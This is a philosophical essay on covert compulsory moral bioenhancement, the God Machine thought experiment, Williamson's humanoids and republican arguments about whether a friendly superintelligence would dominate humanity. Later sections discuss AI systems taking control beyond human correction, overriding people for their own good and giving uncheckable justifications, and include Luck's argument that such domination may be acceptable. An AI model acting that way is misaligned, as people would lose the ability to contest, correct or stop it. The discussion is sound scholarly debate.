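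Crutchfield admits that exposure could destabilise society and its government, but replies that ultimate harm would too. The risk of exposure would grow with time, because the programme would have to continue for generations. Even a 2 percent chance of a leak each year would make exposure more likely than not within 35 years. Austin-Eames expects riots, and fears that people would begin to doubt other treatments such as vaccines. Vaccination appointments would therefore be an especially bad way to deliver the drug. A parent who learned that doctors had given her son a mind-altering drug along with his measles vaccine would have a sensible reason to refuse his next injection, and children could die of measles.

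Crutchfield suggests that administrators who took the drug might be more motivated to keep the secret. They might also find it harder to go on lying to their neighbours.

He says his argument does not depend on a government, or any other particular group or individual, running the programme. The proposal does not need AI either, since waterworks staff could add the drug by hand. But if software controlled the dosing, fewer people would have to know. That would make a leak less likely, but it would also remove workers who might have refused to take part. Whoever controlled the supply could later replace a drug that increased empathy with one that increased obedience, and the public would have no way to find out.

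### What people think of an empathy pill

Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017), in *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement. Evidence that Means Matter Morally*, surveyed people in the United States about a 13-year-old who bullies another pupil. Each participant read about a four-week programme that could increase the bully's empathy, either a daily pill based on oxytocin or a daily video game. The researchers described the two as equally safe and effective. In half the versions, participants were asked to imagine that the bully was their own child, and in the other half that the victim was. Of the 384 people who finished the survey, the researchers kept the 293 who passed a memory test about the story.

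Participants answered on scales from 0 to 100. On every question, the video game scored much higher than the pill:

| Question | Video game's lead over the pill, in points |
|---|---|
| Is it a good idea for the bully to take part? | 42 |
| Is it a good idea to require the bully to take part? | 45 |
| Is it a good idea to require children at risk of becoming bullies to take part? | 27 |
| Is it a good idea to require all children to take part? | 43 |
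| Would society be better off if the general population had to take part? | 31 |
| Would you take part yourself? | 39 |

Participants were about 13 points more favourable to a compulsory pill for somebody else's child than for their own. Of 202 comments that gave reasons against a programme, 68 said that drugs were the wrong remedy. Some people also worried about the pill's safety, although they had read in the story that it was as safe as the game.

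Specker and colleagues conclude that the public does not support using drugs for moral bioenhancement, even though it likes the goal. However, the participants were paid online volunteers judging the case of a school bully, and people might accept more intervention to prevent the end of humanity. The survey also asked only about programmes run openly.

Crutchfield could use these results himself, since they suggest that many people would try to avoid an open programme. They also weaken Austin-Eames's suggestion that most people might welcome compulsory enhancement. But a government that hides a drug because citizens would reject it overrides their refusal, much as the operator does in version 4. The difference is that the government predicts the refusal and prevents them from expressing it.

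### No known drug does what the argument assumes

Crutchfield says that no existing moral bioenhancement is safe and effective enough. Oxytocin, the usual candidate, may improve some people's moral capacities in some conditions, but he does not think it is suitable for widespread use. In 2025, *Why Public Health Is Not About Public Goods* still asked readers to imagine a compound that, "unlike the current iterations", would safely and predictably reduce hostility between groups.

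*The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 85 articles and found that many overestimated what was feasible and remarkably few discussed safety and side effects. Moral enhancement is difficult partly because moral behaviour depends on many capacities. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* warns that greater empathy may make people kinder to their own group and harsher to outsiders. A drug with that effect could make war more likely.

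It is also unclear what the drug should do. Sparrow points out in *Better Living Through Chemistry?* that if changing behaviour in ways we like counts as moral improvement, alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana can already make people "more moral". In *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, Kudlek (2022) finds no consensus on which features an enhancement should have.

Secrecy would make an imperfect drug more dangerous. If one child in 50,000 had seizures after taking it, her doctor would find nothing unusual in her records, and researchers could not compare treated and untreated children. The few people who knew about the programme could look for such patterns, but could not warn doctors without revealing it.

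### Accepting the conditional and rejecting compulsion

In his 2019 article, Crutchfield argues only that if moral bioenhancement ought to be compulsory, it ought to be covert. He notes that the argument "cuts both ways", since someone convinced that compulsion is right could conclude that secrecy is right too, while someone who accepts the conditional but is certain that secret mass treatment is wrong could conclude that compulsion is wrong. In his 2021 book, he goes further and argues that enhancement should be both compulsory and covert.

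It is doubtful that enhancement should be secret if it is compulsory. Taxes, jury service and schooling are compulsory, and few people think they would be more acceptable if governments concealed them. Compulsion is tolerable partly because people can see the law, challenge it in court and vote against those who passed it. A person could therefore believe that an extreme threat would justify compulsory enhancement, but only if it were done openly.

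The alternatives are voluntary enhancement or none. Vojin Rakić favours voluntary enhancement because he thinks compulsion would take away people's free will, which he considers a form of ultimate harm. Persson and Savulescu answer that human choices have always had biological and physical causes, and that some involuntary limits, such as an aversion to hurting others, are good for us. Crutchfield doubts that a voluntary programme would prevent catastrophe, since the people likely to cause one would not volunteer.

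Gibson tries to answer that doubt by comparing behaviour to an infection. When enough people are vaccinated, a disease spreads less easily, which protects the unvaccinated. If cruelty or dishonesty spreads in a similar way, enough volunteers could improve the conduct of people who never took the drug. The argument is most plausible for harms that depend on the habits of millions, such as climate change, where each person who changes makes some difference. It is much less reassuring about a lone attacker with an engineered virus, because a single person whose conduct doesn't improve could still cause a catastrophe.

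## A machine that blocks only grave wrongs

Savulescu and Persson, who proposed compulsory moral enhancement, have also imagined a much more selective intervention than a drug for everyone. In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (2012), a computer reads every human mind but changes only the minds of people about to do something terrible.

### How the God Machine works

The story takes place in 2050. Scientists have genetically altered human embryos so that a computer can measure and control the activity of single neurons. A worldwide network links everyone to the God Machine, a self-learning computer that monitors their thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions. It can change any of these within nanoseconds without the person noticing. If a man intends to murder an innocent person and would inevitably do so, the machine intervenes and he "changes his mind". It does not intervene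 in minor lying and cheating. It rarely has to intervene at all, because moral bioenhancement has already made most people in the story altruistic and fair.

In *Autonomy and the Ethics of Biological Behaviour Modification*, Savulescu, Douglas and Persson retell the story with a more familiar device. By 2100, parents have phones implanted in their children's earlobes so that the children can communicate by thought, and governments later give the implants to all newborns. Then a government spin-off learns to hack the phone network, detect grossly immoral intentions and change them. The parents in this version agreed to a phone, but nobody asked them about mind control. They are like the woman in version 2 of the dispenser, who accepted a machine without knowing what it would do.

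In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) do not expect anyone to build a God Machine in the foreseeable future, if ever. They use it to find out whether anything can rationally justify the horror most people feel at the idea.

### Protecting victims

The machine stops a would-be murderer to save his victim, so this is not paternalism. He may also benefit by avoiding decades in prison, but that is not the main reason for stopping him. Sparrow notes that Savulescu and Persson appeal instead to Mill's harm principle.

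The harm principle permits stopping the man but does not specify how. Persson and Savulescu accept that interfering with anyone's freedom is bad in itself, and that only preventing something worse can justify it. Their machine therefore blocks murder, torture and rape but not petty theft.

Blocking only grave wrongs is much better targeted than secretly drugging a population, although the machine still has to read everybody's mind. The machine in the story also makes no mistakes, because the story stipulates that the murder would otherwise have happened. Most alarms from a real detector of murderous intentions would be false, as they were with the software that looked for patients at risk of a bleed.

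### People who choose to be connected

Savulescu and colleagues accept that the machine takes away the freedom to do grave wrongs, but they describe two circumstances in which it might leave a person's autonomy intact. In one, the machine blocks an act that would have come from a desire that is irrational or not truly the person's own. In the other, the person has chosen to be connected. They think it is most plausible that autonomy survives when both are true, as with Ulysses and his crew.

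Suppose a man has twice attacked his brother while drunk and fears doing it again. If he understands how the machine works and asks to be connected, he has given informed consent, and the machine carries out his own plan. Sparrow, otherwise a critic, accepts cases like this. He writes that, at worst, an earlier self tyrannises a later one, which people have a right to do to themselves within limits. He adds that Ulysses needed no special technology, since he could have kept himself from the helm by getting too drunk to reach it.

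The man's consent covers only himself, but the God Machine is connected to everybody. If connection were voluntary, the most dangerous people would not sign up, as with voluntary moral enhancement. Volunteers, though, could set terms that the people in the story never get, such as a message after each intervention and the right to disconnect when sober.

The 2012 paper also describes a character called the Freedom Lover, who plans to take a course of moral enhancement. One attraction of the course is that the machine would have no reason to change the mind of someone who never wants to do grave wrongs. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment and what they reveal* (2020) questions the Freedom Lover's rationale and argues that Savulescu and Persson's notion of "complete freedom" is too strict. The Freedom Lover would still be under surveillance after the course, since the machine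 would have to keep reading his mind to confirm that he was harmless.

### The freedom to fall

The philosopher John Harris made the best-known objection in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, before the God Machine paper appeared. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God describes man as "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks the ability to be good is worthless without this freedom to fall, and says he would not give up freedom even to survive.

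Savulescu and colleagues compare this with the free will defence, the theological argument that God permits evil because the freedom to do evil is worth the evil that results. Persson and Savulescu reply with Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who hears of parents abusing their small daughter and asks why anyone should learn about good and evil if it takes such suffering. Harris objects that the machine would stop people from learning from their moral mistakes. They answer that people could still learn from lesser wrongs, such as tax evasion. That seems right, since few parents would let one child seriously injure another so that the first could learn from it.

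Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, points out that Harris sometimes means the freedom to choose a wrong and sometimes the freedom to carry it out. A person can have the first freedom without the second. In Anthony Burgess's *A Clockwork Orange*, doctors condition the violent Alex to become too nauseous to act whenever he starts to form a violent intention. He can still want to hurt people, but he can't do it. A different treatment might change his feelings so that he never decided to hurt anyone. The God Machine is closer to this treatment, because it changes the decision itself.

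On Pugh's reading, Harris values the two freedoms together. A moral agent's choices must be able to affect what happens in the world, but under the God Machine an innocent person survives whatever the would-be murderer decides. Pugh thinks this view is consistent but leaves Harris with a difficulty. If a good life requires acting virtuously, it may also require friends and health, which other people's crimes can take away, and a murder victim loses every freedom she had. The machine also would not interfere with most moral choices, so people could still decide whether to visit a sick neighbour or keep a promise, and those decisions would still have effects.

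### Mechanisms that never act

In a 1969 article, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt challenged the principle of alternate possibilities, which holds that people are morally responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise. Persson and Savulescu adapt his argument. Suppose Anna would inherit money if her uncle died. She considers shooting him and decides against it because it would be wrong. Unknown to her, a mechanism in her brain would have reversed her decision if she had been about to choose murder, but it never acted. She decided for the same reasons as someone without the mechanism, so she deserves the same credit, even though she could not have decided to kill him.

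This is a strong argument about responsibility when the mechanism stays idle. Even philosophers who keep a version of the principle can hold Anna responsible. Pugh describes a view on which, to be responsible, she needs control only over whether her restraint comes from her or from the mechanism. She had that control, although her uncle would have lived either way.

Harris compares Anna to a person in a locked room who doesn't know that it is locked, and says that such a person is not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree, but argue that if he wants to stay, he still stays freely. If he could check the door but doesn't bother because he wants to stay anyway, it would be odd to say that he stays unfreely because of a lock he freely chose not to test.

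The example comes from John Locke, who thought the man stays voluntarily but is "not at liberty not to stay". Both sides can accept this description. Persson and Savulescu are right about the act of staying, and Harris is right that the man lacks a freedom he thinks he has. In *How Narrow the Strait!* (2014), Harris insists that his main concern is this missing liberty, not whether people deserve praise.

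In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) gives examples of losses that people never discover. An official secretly cancels a woman's passport, but she never tries to travel. A machine erases Harris's Italian while he sleeps, and he dies without ever trying to speak it again. Seriously ill people hoard painkillers so that they can end their lives if they need to, and the God Machine replaces the pills with sugar.

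These examples show that a restriction can take something from a person even if it never has to intervene. But travel, Italian and control over one's own death are worth having, and it is much harder to see what Anna loses when she can no longer murder her uncle. Harris also claims that swapping the painkillers is just what the God Machine would do. This is unfair to Persson and Savulescu, because their machine protects people from others, while swapping the painkillers would protect patients from their own decisions, which is paternalism.

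Harris also objects that rejecting the principle Frankfurt attacks means giving up the idea that people have a duty to do only what they are able to do. Persson and Savulescu deny this. If the man in the locked room had promised to sit with a patient there, he would have a duty to stay, and he would be able to do so.

The God Machine reads everyone's thoughts even when it changes nothing. Persson and Savulescu point out that billions of people believe in an all-knowing God and don't complain that God violates their privacy. They suggest that there may be no right to privacy. But a believer doesn't expect God to sell her thoughts or lose them in a data breach, and the people who build a computer could do either. Sparrow's objection that the machine dominates people also applies when it isn't intervening.

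### When the machine acts

Frankfurt's argument works only if the mechanism does not intervene. Suppose Anna decides to shoot her uncle, and the God Machine reverses her decision. Persson and Savulescu judge responsibility by what actually led to a choice, which here includes the machine's intervention, so by their test Anna deserves no credit for sparing him.

Savulescu and colleagues write that a would-be murderer "experiences a life of complete freedom, though she has not been free". They do not claim that Anna acted freely, so the justification for changing her mind has to come from what it prevents. According to a 2014 review by Specker and colleagues, Savulescu and Persson think that preventing a serious crime outweighs any loss of freedom. This is convincing in a case as clear as Anna's, where almost anyone who saw her raise the gun would grab her arm.

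Changing Anna's intention is a stranger intervention than grabbing her arm. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment and what they reveal* questions whether such a change makes sense, given how philosophers usually relate intentions to beliefs and desires. Anna intends to shoot her uncle because she wants his money and believes his death would bring it to her. If the machine removed only the intention, the same desire and belief might produce it again a minute later. If it also removed her greed, it would change much more than one decision.

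Persson and Savulescu allow that the machine might make a person "forget about the whole thing". If Anna had planned the murder for a month, she would have to forget that planning too, and would then need an explanation for the gun in her handbag. These difficulties make a small, unnoticed correction much less plausible, though they do not prove that the machine is impossible.

The same article objects that people could no longer praise themselves or others with any confidence for not committing terrible acts. When Anna puts the gun away, neither she nor anyone else can tell whether she stopped herself or the machine stopped her. This hardly matters for most people, since they don't expect praise for not committing murder. It matters more to a man with a violent past who has kept his temper for ten years and would like to know whether he has changed. The machine could tell people when it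 had acted, but then its interventions would no longer be secret.

### Who would review the machine?

Another of the article's objections is the slippery slope. Descriptions of the God Machine differ in what it would block. The version Persson and Savulescu described in 2016 would not block tax evasion. In the 2100 story, the government blocks every act that would have led to prison, which in many countries includes serious tax evasion. A government that imprisons journalists could use the same rule to stop them from wanting to write.

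Persson and Savulescu also suggest that the machine could prevent people from doing grave wrongs unintentionally. A careless driver about to run over a child has no murderous intention for the machine to change, so it would have to control his attention or his hands. It might have to do the same for anyone who drives, cooks or looks after a baby.

Harris worries that the machine could extend its own powers. He thinks a true God Machine would have to think for itself and could not be relied on to follow its programme. It might conclude that beauty and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and arrange for all future children to be born blind and incapable of such pleasure. This is an extreme example, but Savulescu and Persson did describe a self-learning and self-developing computer, so they cannot simply answer that it would do as it was told.

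Harris asks how anyone could regulate, challenge or review such a machine, as people can review the decisions of a liberal democracy. Persson and Savulescu answer that a democratically elected assembly could review it regularly. The assembly would decide borderline cases, and would have more reason to block a permitted kind of act if people began to commit it often. But some acts would be permanently blacklisted, including killing or torturing innocent people who have not consented, and others would be permanently whitelisted. If members were about to remove an act from either list, the machine would change their minds too. Persson and Savulescu accept that this limits democracy, but reply that democracy is fallible, as Hitler's rise to power in 1933 showed.

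Many constitutions limit what a majority can do. Since 1949, Germany's constitution has forbidden any amendment that abandons human dignity or democracy. Legislators could still vote for such an amendment, and if the constitutional court struck it down, they could argue that the court was wrong. Under the God Machine, a member who votes to keep the blacklist cannot tell whether she was persuaded or altered, so her vote is poor evidence that the list is right.

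An irrevocable list also makes any mistakes in it permanent. Until 1991, English law did not treat rape within marriage as a crime. If Victorian legislators had put a husband's "rights" on the whitelist, the machine would have stopped every later assembly from removing them.

The assembly would review types of act. A person whose mind the machine had changed could not appeal to the assembly, because she wouldn't know that anything had happened. The assembly could reduce this problem by having auditors examine a record of individual interventions. The auditors might discover that the machine was blocking people it should have left alone, but they would still have to ask those people what they had been planning and why.

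### Preventing a crime and punishing it

Harris compares living under the God Machine to selling oneself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu prefer a comparison with the law, which already denies people the freedom to murder but leaves them too free to be called slaves. They admit that their machine goes further, because people can break a law and risk punishment but cannot commit the acts the machine blocks.

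Preventing a murder has advantages over punishing it. Imprisoning the murderer for life can't bring back the victim, and it takes away decades of the murderer's freedom, whereas the machine would have changed one decision. Police already try to stop terrorists before they attack, and Persson and Savulescu regard the machine as a particularly effective way to do this.

Pugh uses prison to challenge Harris. Imprisonment takes away the freedom to commit many crimes, and some countries keep people locked up after they have served their sentences because officials think they are likely to reoffend. If Harris accepts prison, he has to explain why changing a man's mind is worse. The philosopher Neil Levy's parity principle holds that we should judge an intervention in the brain by its costs and benefits, not by the kind of method it uses. Pugh mentions a US naval jail that painted its holding cells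 a particular shade of pink after studies suggested that the colour reduced violence. The prisoners did not agree to having their moods influenced this way either, and it is unclear whether Harris would object.

But prison and the machine differ in a way that should count under the parity principle. A prisoner can go on believing that his conviction was unjust. He can say so to his lawyer, write to a newspaper or appeal. The God Machine removes a person's intention before he acts on it, and perhaps also the thoughts he would have used to defend it. This loss matters little if he was planning to torture someone, but it matters a great deal if the machine has misjudged him.

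Laws can also be wrong, or too simple for an unusual case, and then it can be good that people are able to break them. In July 1944 German officers tried to kill Hitler with a bomb. It killed a stenographer and three other people, but Hitler survived. A machine that absolutely prohibited killing innocent people would have stopped the officers, and no assembly could have made an exception. Persson and Savulescu could answer that such cases are rare and that the machine would have stopped Hitler's crimes first. The second point holds only if somebody had connected Hitler to the machine and classified his acts correctly.

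The machine could also prevent a murder without changing anyone's mind. If it jammed Anna's gun, her uncle would survive just as surely, and she would know what she had tried to do. A machine that could only jam guns would save fewer people, because murderers also use poison or their bare hands. But even when the machine can save her uncle only by changing Anna's mind, it need not do so in secret. Secrecy might spare her from punishment for a murder she did not commit, but her uncle would keep seeing her without knowing that she had tried to kill him. If the machine is meant to protect victims, he has a strong claim to be told.

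## Peaceful rule by a benevolent machine

In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots called humanoids take over a small town. Their orders are to serve people, obey them and guard them from harm. They do all the work and stop people from doing anything dangerous, such as driving a car. If someone remains unhappy, they operate on his brain. The humanoids' inventor tries to stop them and fails. They operate on him, and he wakes up cheerful and no longer objects to them. At the end another man, Underhill, assures a humanoid that he is happy because he fears it will operate on him too.

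Unlike the God Machine, which changes the minds only of people about to do something terrible, the humanoids manage everybody, for their own good. They take over without a war, and by the end nobody complains. People who are safe and content might seem to have nothing to complain about.

### Contentment produced by the controller

Underhill's statement is poor evidence of what he thinks, since he expects surgery if he says anything else. The inventor is sincere, but the humanoids made him cheerful, and they would have done so whether or not he agreed to their rule.

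Suppose a town has 100 residents, and 40 of them would agree to the humanoids' rule if they understood it. The humanoids operate on the other 60, and a survey then finds that all 100 are content. In a second town nobody would have agreed, so the humanoids operate on everybody, and the survey gives the same result. An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Here a resident is certain to report being content whether or not she would have agreed, so the survey is no evidence of how many people would have agreed.

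An insulin pump user's satisfaction is better evidence, because the pump does nothing to change her opinion of it, and people who dislike their pumps can say so and stop using them. But even sincere, well-founded satisfaction is not consent. In version 2 of the dispenser, the woman might be delighted with how she sleeps even though nobody has asked her whether a machine may change her dose.

A defender of the humanoids could borrow Crutchfield's point that all our mental states have outside causes. Sparrow answers a similar argument about moral enhancement by contrasting enhancement with education. A teacher who shapes a pupil's values must be able to justify them with reasons the pupil could accept, and the pupil may argue back and change the teacher's mind. Someone who alters a brain directly needs only a method that works, and the resulting desires are, in Sparrow's phrase, "foisted upon"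 the person. He thinks this difference matters even if both methods produce identical changes in the brain.

Sparrow acknowledges that raising children may involve some plain conditioning, so the contrast is not perfectly sharp, but it is still easy to apply to the humanoids. A woman brought up to love village life can hear about the city, and some people like her move there. The inventor can be told exactly what the humanoids did to him, but the surgery has removed whatever would have made him mind. Even if they offered to reverse the operation and he declined, we would learn little from his refusal.

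Sparrow also warns that making people docile is probably much easier than making them act for the right reasons. A government with the technology to do the latter could therefore use it to make people docile instead, and then point to how few were protesting.

### Pettit's conditions for domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a tradition that he calls republican, after ancient Rome, in which a person is free only if she is not subject to a master. A slave whose master lets him do as he likes is still a slave. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit gives three conditions for domination. One agent dominates another to the extent that it has:

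- the capacity to interfere,
- on an arbitrary basis,
- in certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, counts four things as interference: removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. Interference is arbitrary if the agent can choose it at will and nothing forces the agent to respect the interests of the people affected as they see them. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, quotes an earlier version of the definition that has "with impunity and at will" instead of "on an arbitrary basis". For example, an employer who can fire a woman for her political opinions dominates her even if he lets her say what she likes at election time, because she speaks freely only while he allows it.

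Interference without domination is also possible. Hamilton repeats Pettit's example of an alcoholic who is grateful to a friend for locking the drinks cupboard. Governments interfere with everyone through taxes and laws, and Pettit thinks they can do so without dominating their citizens. His test is whether people can more or less effectively contest decisions that do not answer to their interests or ideas. A wise king who listens to nobody would fail this test, because it does not depend on how good the decisions are.

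Someone can therefore live under domination without knowing or minding. Pettit describes a person who learns only afterwards that somebody had such power over her. She can see that she was not fully free at the time, although nothing happened to her and she felt no fear. Similarly, the residents of Williamson's town could be unfree even if the humanoids had never needed to operate on anyone.

### A kind owner's pet

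Sparrow first used Pettit's account against the God Machine. The techniques that let it change a murderer's intention would also let it change anyone's motives for any purpose. Sparrow compares the machine to a benevolent slave-owner who leaves his slave alone but could wreck all the slave's plans tomorrow. He concludes that the machine takes away people's freedom "altogether", even if it never alters their minds.

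"Altogether" seems too strong, since Pettit allows that domination comes in degrees, and slaves have no elected assembly like the one that reviews the machine in Persson and Savulescu's later version. But that assembly could not change the machine's permanent lists, and people whose minds the machine had altered could not appeal. Much of the machine's power would therefore still fail Pettit's test.

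Ten years later, Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, extended the argument to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. He begins with the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that once computers got control, we would survive at their sufferance, and "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Many researchers have since worked on making such machines friendly, so that they keep looking after human interests. Sparrow thinks friendliness would not solve the problem, because even a kind owner's pet is free only as long as its owner permits it.

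One reply is that a friendly machine would interfere only when this was in our interests. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Another reply is that the machine could ask people what they want and then carry it out. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but says that a government must also be "hostage to reason". If it fails to convince its citizens, they must be able to check it and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power, in which case people could advise the machine but not stop it.

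Much of Sparrow's argument depends on this assumption, which he takes from the people he is criticising and does not defend. If people kept a reliable way to stop the machine, his case against a machine that listens would be much weaker.

The hardest case for Sparrow is a machine that could never want to harm anyone. He admits that this case pushes republican ideas about liberty to their limits, but replies that we would still be at the machine's mercy, because it could "eat" us if it did want to. He also doubts that anyone could limit what a superintelligence wants in this way, and points out that a fixed idea of our interests might turn out to be wrong and would then be impossible to correct.

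The reply about what the machine could do if it wanted to is unconvincing if the machine cannot have that desire. A bank vault would crush anyone it fell on, but nobody is at the mercy of a vault bolted to the floor. The point about fixed ideas is stronger. If designers permanently build their view of a good life into a machine that rules everyone, they have exercised a great deal of discretion, even though the machine has none. People born a century later would live under a decision they could not contest or reverse.

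Sparrow also uses Pettit's eyeball test of whether people can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. We could not meet a superintelligence as equals, and Sparrow expects people to pander to it, much as dogs and cats work to please whoever feeds them. Underhill panders in this way when he tells the humanoid how happy he is.

Sparrow accepts that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become AI's pets, though he doesn't say what they are. One might be that an asteroid is heading for Earth and only a superintelligence could deflect it. But he thinks that anyone who believes superintelligence is a real prospect should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

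### Can something without a will dominate anyone?

Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram take nearly the opposite view of government by algorithm. According to Hamilton, they argue that algorithms have no will or intentions and so cannot dominate people. Replacing officials with software could therefore reduce domination, since hunger or pride may lead a clerk to treat someone worse. But they accept that a bank's lending software could pass on the bank's will, so customers must be able to challenge its decisions.

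This argument works well for simple software but poorly for superintelligence. Pettit describes an agent as a system that can reliably achieve a goal in changing circumstances, guided by its representations of them. He distinguishes agents that make new plans for unforeseen situations from agents that only choose among ready-made plans. He is writing about people and organisations, but the distinction fits machines well. The dispenser chooses from a short list of responses, while a superintelligence would make its own plans. Pettit adds that an agent can dominate only if it is aware of its power. The dispenser isn't aware of anything, so if anyone dominates the woman, it is the operator. A superintelligence that knew what it could do to people might meet all of Pettit's conditions by itself.

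Pettit's paper, a draft for a September 2026 seminar, replies to the philosopher Niko Kolodny. Kolodny thinks republicans have misidentified what is wrong with slavery and similar relations. In his view, the basic complaint is about subordination, or standing below another person in a social hierarchy. He considers it a category mistake to say that an individual ranks below a collective body such as a state, because only natural persons can be superiors or inferiors.

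Kolodny's view would imply that a machine with no people behind it could not subordinate anyone, however much power it had. Some people might find this comforting, since nobody would be looking down on them. But Underhill could not drive his car or speak his mind, and remembering that humanoids are not people would not make him freer. The complaint about power therefore fits this case better than the complaint about rank. Kolodny could still object to the people who own or direct a machine, and in practice such people would probably exist.

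The two accounts also differ about the effect of goodwill. Pettit discusses Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose society gives the husband power over his wife. Subordination requires that Torvald exercise or endorse his power, or that Nora submit to it. If he had goodwill and regretted having the power, her subordination could end, but he would still dominate her until the law changed. A friendly superintelligence would be in Torvald's position. Even if it regretted its power over us, we would still depend on its goodwill.

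Kolodny objects that republicans worry too much about mere possibilities. Any group of strangers could in theory join forces against a person, so on the republican view she would be dominated everywhere and always. Pettit answers that she is dominated only if an agent who can interfere with her already exists. On Pettit's view, the chance that such an agent will come to exist is a risk, which should worry her in proportion to its probability.

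This answer makes Sparrow's argument more precise. A superintelligence that was already running and could overrule us at will would dominate us, even if it would almost certainly never do so. An AI system that might gain such power in ten years does not dominate anyone yet, and how far we should go to prevent it from gaining that power depends partly on how likely that is.

Kolodny's other objection is that if the people as a body can control the state, they may seem to have a dominating power over each citizen. Pettit replies that voters can act together only in a few ways set in advance, such as choosing representatives or challenging a law. He compares them to drivers, who avoid collisions by jointly following the rules of the road but have no joint plan for attacking cyclists. By the same reasoning, a committee that could only halt a powerful machine would be less dangerous than one that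 could also direct it against somebody.

### Would the argument also condemn God?

If even the best outcome of building superintelligence is bad, there is no need to estimate the odds of the others. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, compares this to boarding a plane when the best that can happen is a hijacking after which everyone eventually gets off safely. Luck therefore examines Sparrow's argument closely, and breaks it into three premises and a conclusion:

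1. Freedom is something we should want.
2. Anyone who should want freedom should also want to live without a dominator.
3. Anyone who should want to live without a dominator should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.
4. So we should not want one to exist.

Premise 3 depends on the claim that even a friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices. Luck replaces the superintelligence with God, understood as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. Like a benevolent dictator, God might interfere only for our benefit, but we could not overthrow God or look God in the eye as equals.

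Sparrow also suggests that a machine incapable of certain desires might not be a genuine agent. Luck points out that philosophers usually regard God as an agent, even though God cannot want anything immoral. Most people are agents too, though they are unable to want to torture a child for fun. So if Sparrow's argument works, we should also hope that God does not exist, and anyone who wants a perfectly good God to exist has to reject one of its premises.

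Some people would accept the conclusion about God. The philosopher Thomas Nagel has written that he hopes there is no God and does not want the universe to be like that. Building a superintelligence also carries a risk that hoping for God does not. God is good by definition, while engineers would have to rely on tests to judge whether their machine was good, and a mistake might be impossible to undo. The comparison with God shows at most that a perfect ruler would be acceptable, and leaves open whether anyone should try to make one.

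Luck rejects premise 1 and defends this with two imagined futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps people transform themselves, and they become decadent and fearful. To protect their luxuries, they decide to attack every alien civilisation that has superintelligence or is close to it. In one future, the machine cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the machine steps in before the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the machine dominates us.

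Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" rather than maximal freedom. An ideal dominator would leave us as much freedom as possible but keep the power to interfere when that was right. Luck does not think it should correct every wrong. It should stop a parent who burns a child with a cigarette, but not one who scolds a child slightly too harshly.

Most people would probably agree about the two futures, but the example does not support managing people for their own good. The machine stops an attack on others, which Mill's harm principle allows, and a machine could have the power to stop a war without any control over a woman's sedatives.

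A republican could also agree with Luck's verdict while still wanting everyone to be free, because the humans in the story are about to dominate or destroy everyone else, and the aliens' freedom counts too. She would then look for the least power that could protect the aliens, such as a machine that could only disable warships. Luck could answer that a decadent but clever humanity would soon find a way round it. He would also be right that people who plan an atrocity can't be the only ones with a say in whether the machine may stop them.

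### Parents, children and the right reasons

Luck finds support for optimal freedom in the way parents raise children. He quotes the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents cannot raise children without some power to interfere arbitrarily in their lives. Removing this power, she argues, would deprive children of things that matter more, including adequate care and closeness to their parents. Gheaus therefore calls for the least dominating way of raising children that still provides these goods.

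Luck does not claim that adults are like children. He says that children are vulnerable in ways adults are not, and uses parenting only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. It does show this, but parents' power is acceptable partly because of features that a superintelligence's power might lack:

- It ends. A girl of seventeen has more say than she had at seven, and in many countries she is legally independent at eighteen. Adults would not outgrow a superintelligence.
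- Other people can check it. A teacher who notices burns on a child can call social services, and a court can remove the child. Nobody would be in a position to remove humanity from a machine that could defeat any opposition.
- Parents were once children and will probably grow old and need care themselves, which gives them some idea of what it is like to depend on others.

Under Gheaus's standard, a superintelligence may dominate adults only if a less dominating arrangement could not provide the same goods. This also creates a difficulty for Luck, because a machine that advises people and leaves the decision to them could provide many of those goods.

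Luck's argument depends mostly on the phrase "for the right reasons." It assumes that there are right reasons for overriding people, that the machine would know them and act on them, and that we could find this out before giving it power. Luck thinks a superintelligence could distinguish permissible from impermissible interference far better than we can. It might, but that wouldn't help us tell them apart. If a machine cancelled an election and said that the likely winner would have started a war, people would hear the same explanation whether the machine was good or preferred to stay in charge. They couldn't check the explanation, because the likely winner would never take office.

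Luck's standard specifies which ruler would be acceptable, but not how people could recognise one. Under Pettit's contestation test, people need only find out whether they can challenge and change a decision, which is easier. Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent, but he claims that if it were, the loss of freedom would not by itself make its existence bad.

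### Does knowing better give a machine authority?

Even a machine that dominates us might have a right to be obeyed. Under the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's service conception of authority, an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. This conception doesn't require consent, so it is one of the best defences available to an operator who never asked for consent.

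On Raz's account, a man who wants to avoid dangerously low blood sugar has reason to follow a machine's instructions about insulin if they help him avoid it better than his own guesses would. But the instructions must serve the person's own reasons. A woman who would rather lie awake than feel foggy has a reason to refuse a sedative, and a machine that counted only her hours of sleep would not be serving her.

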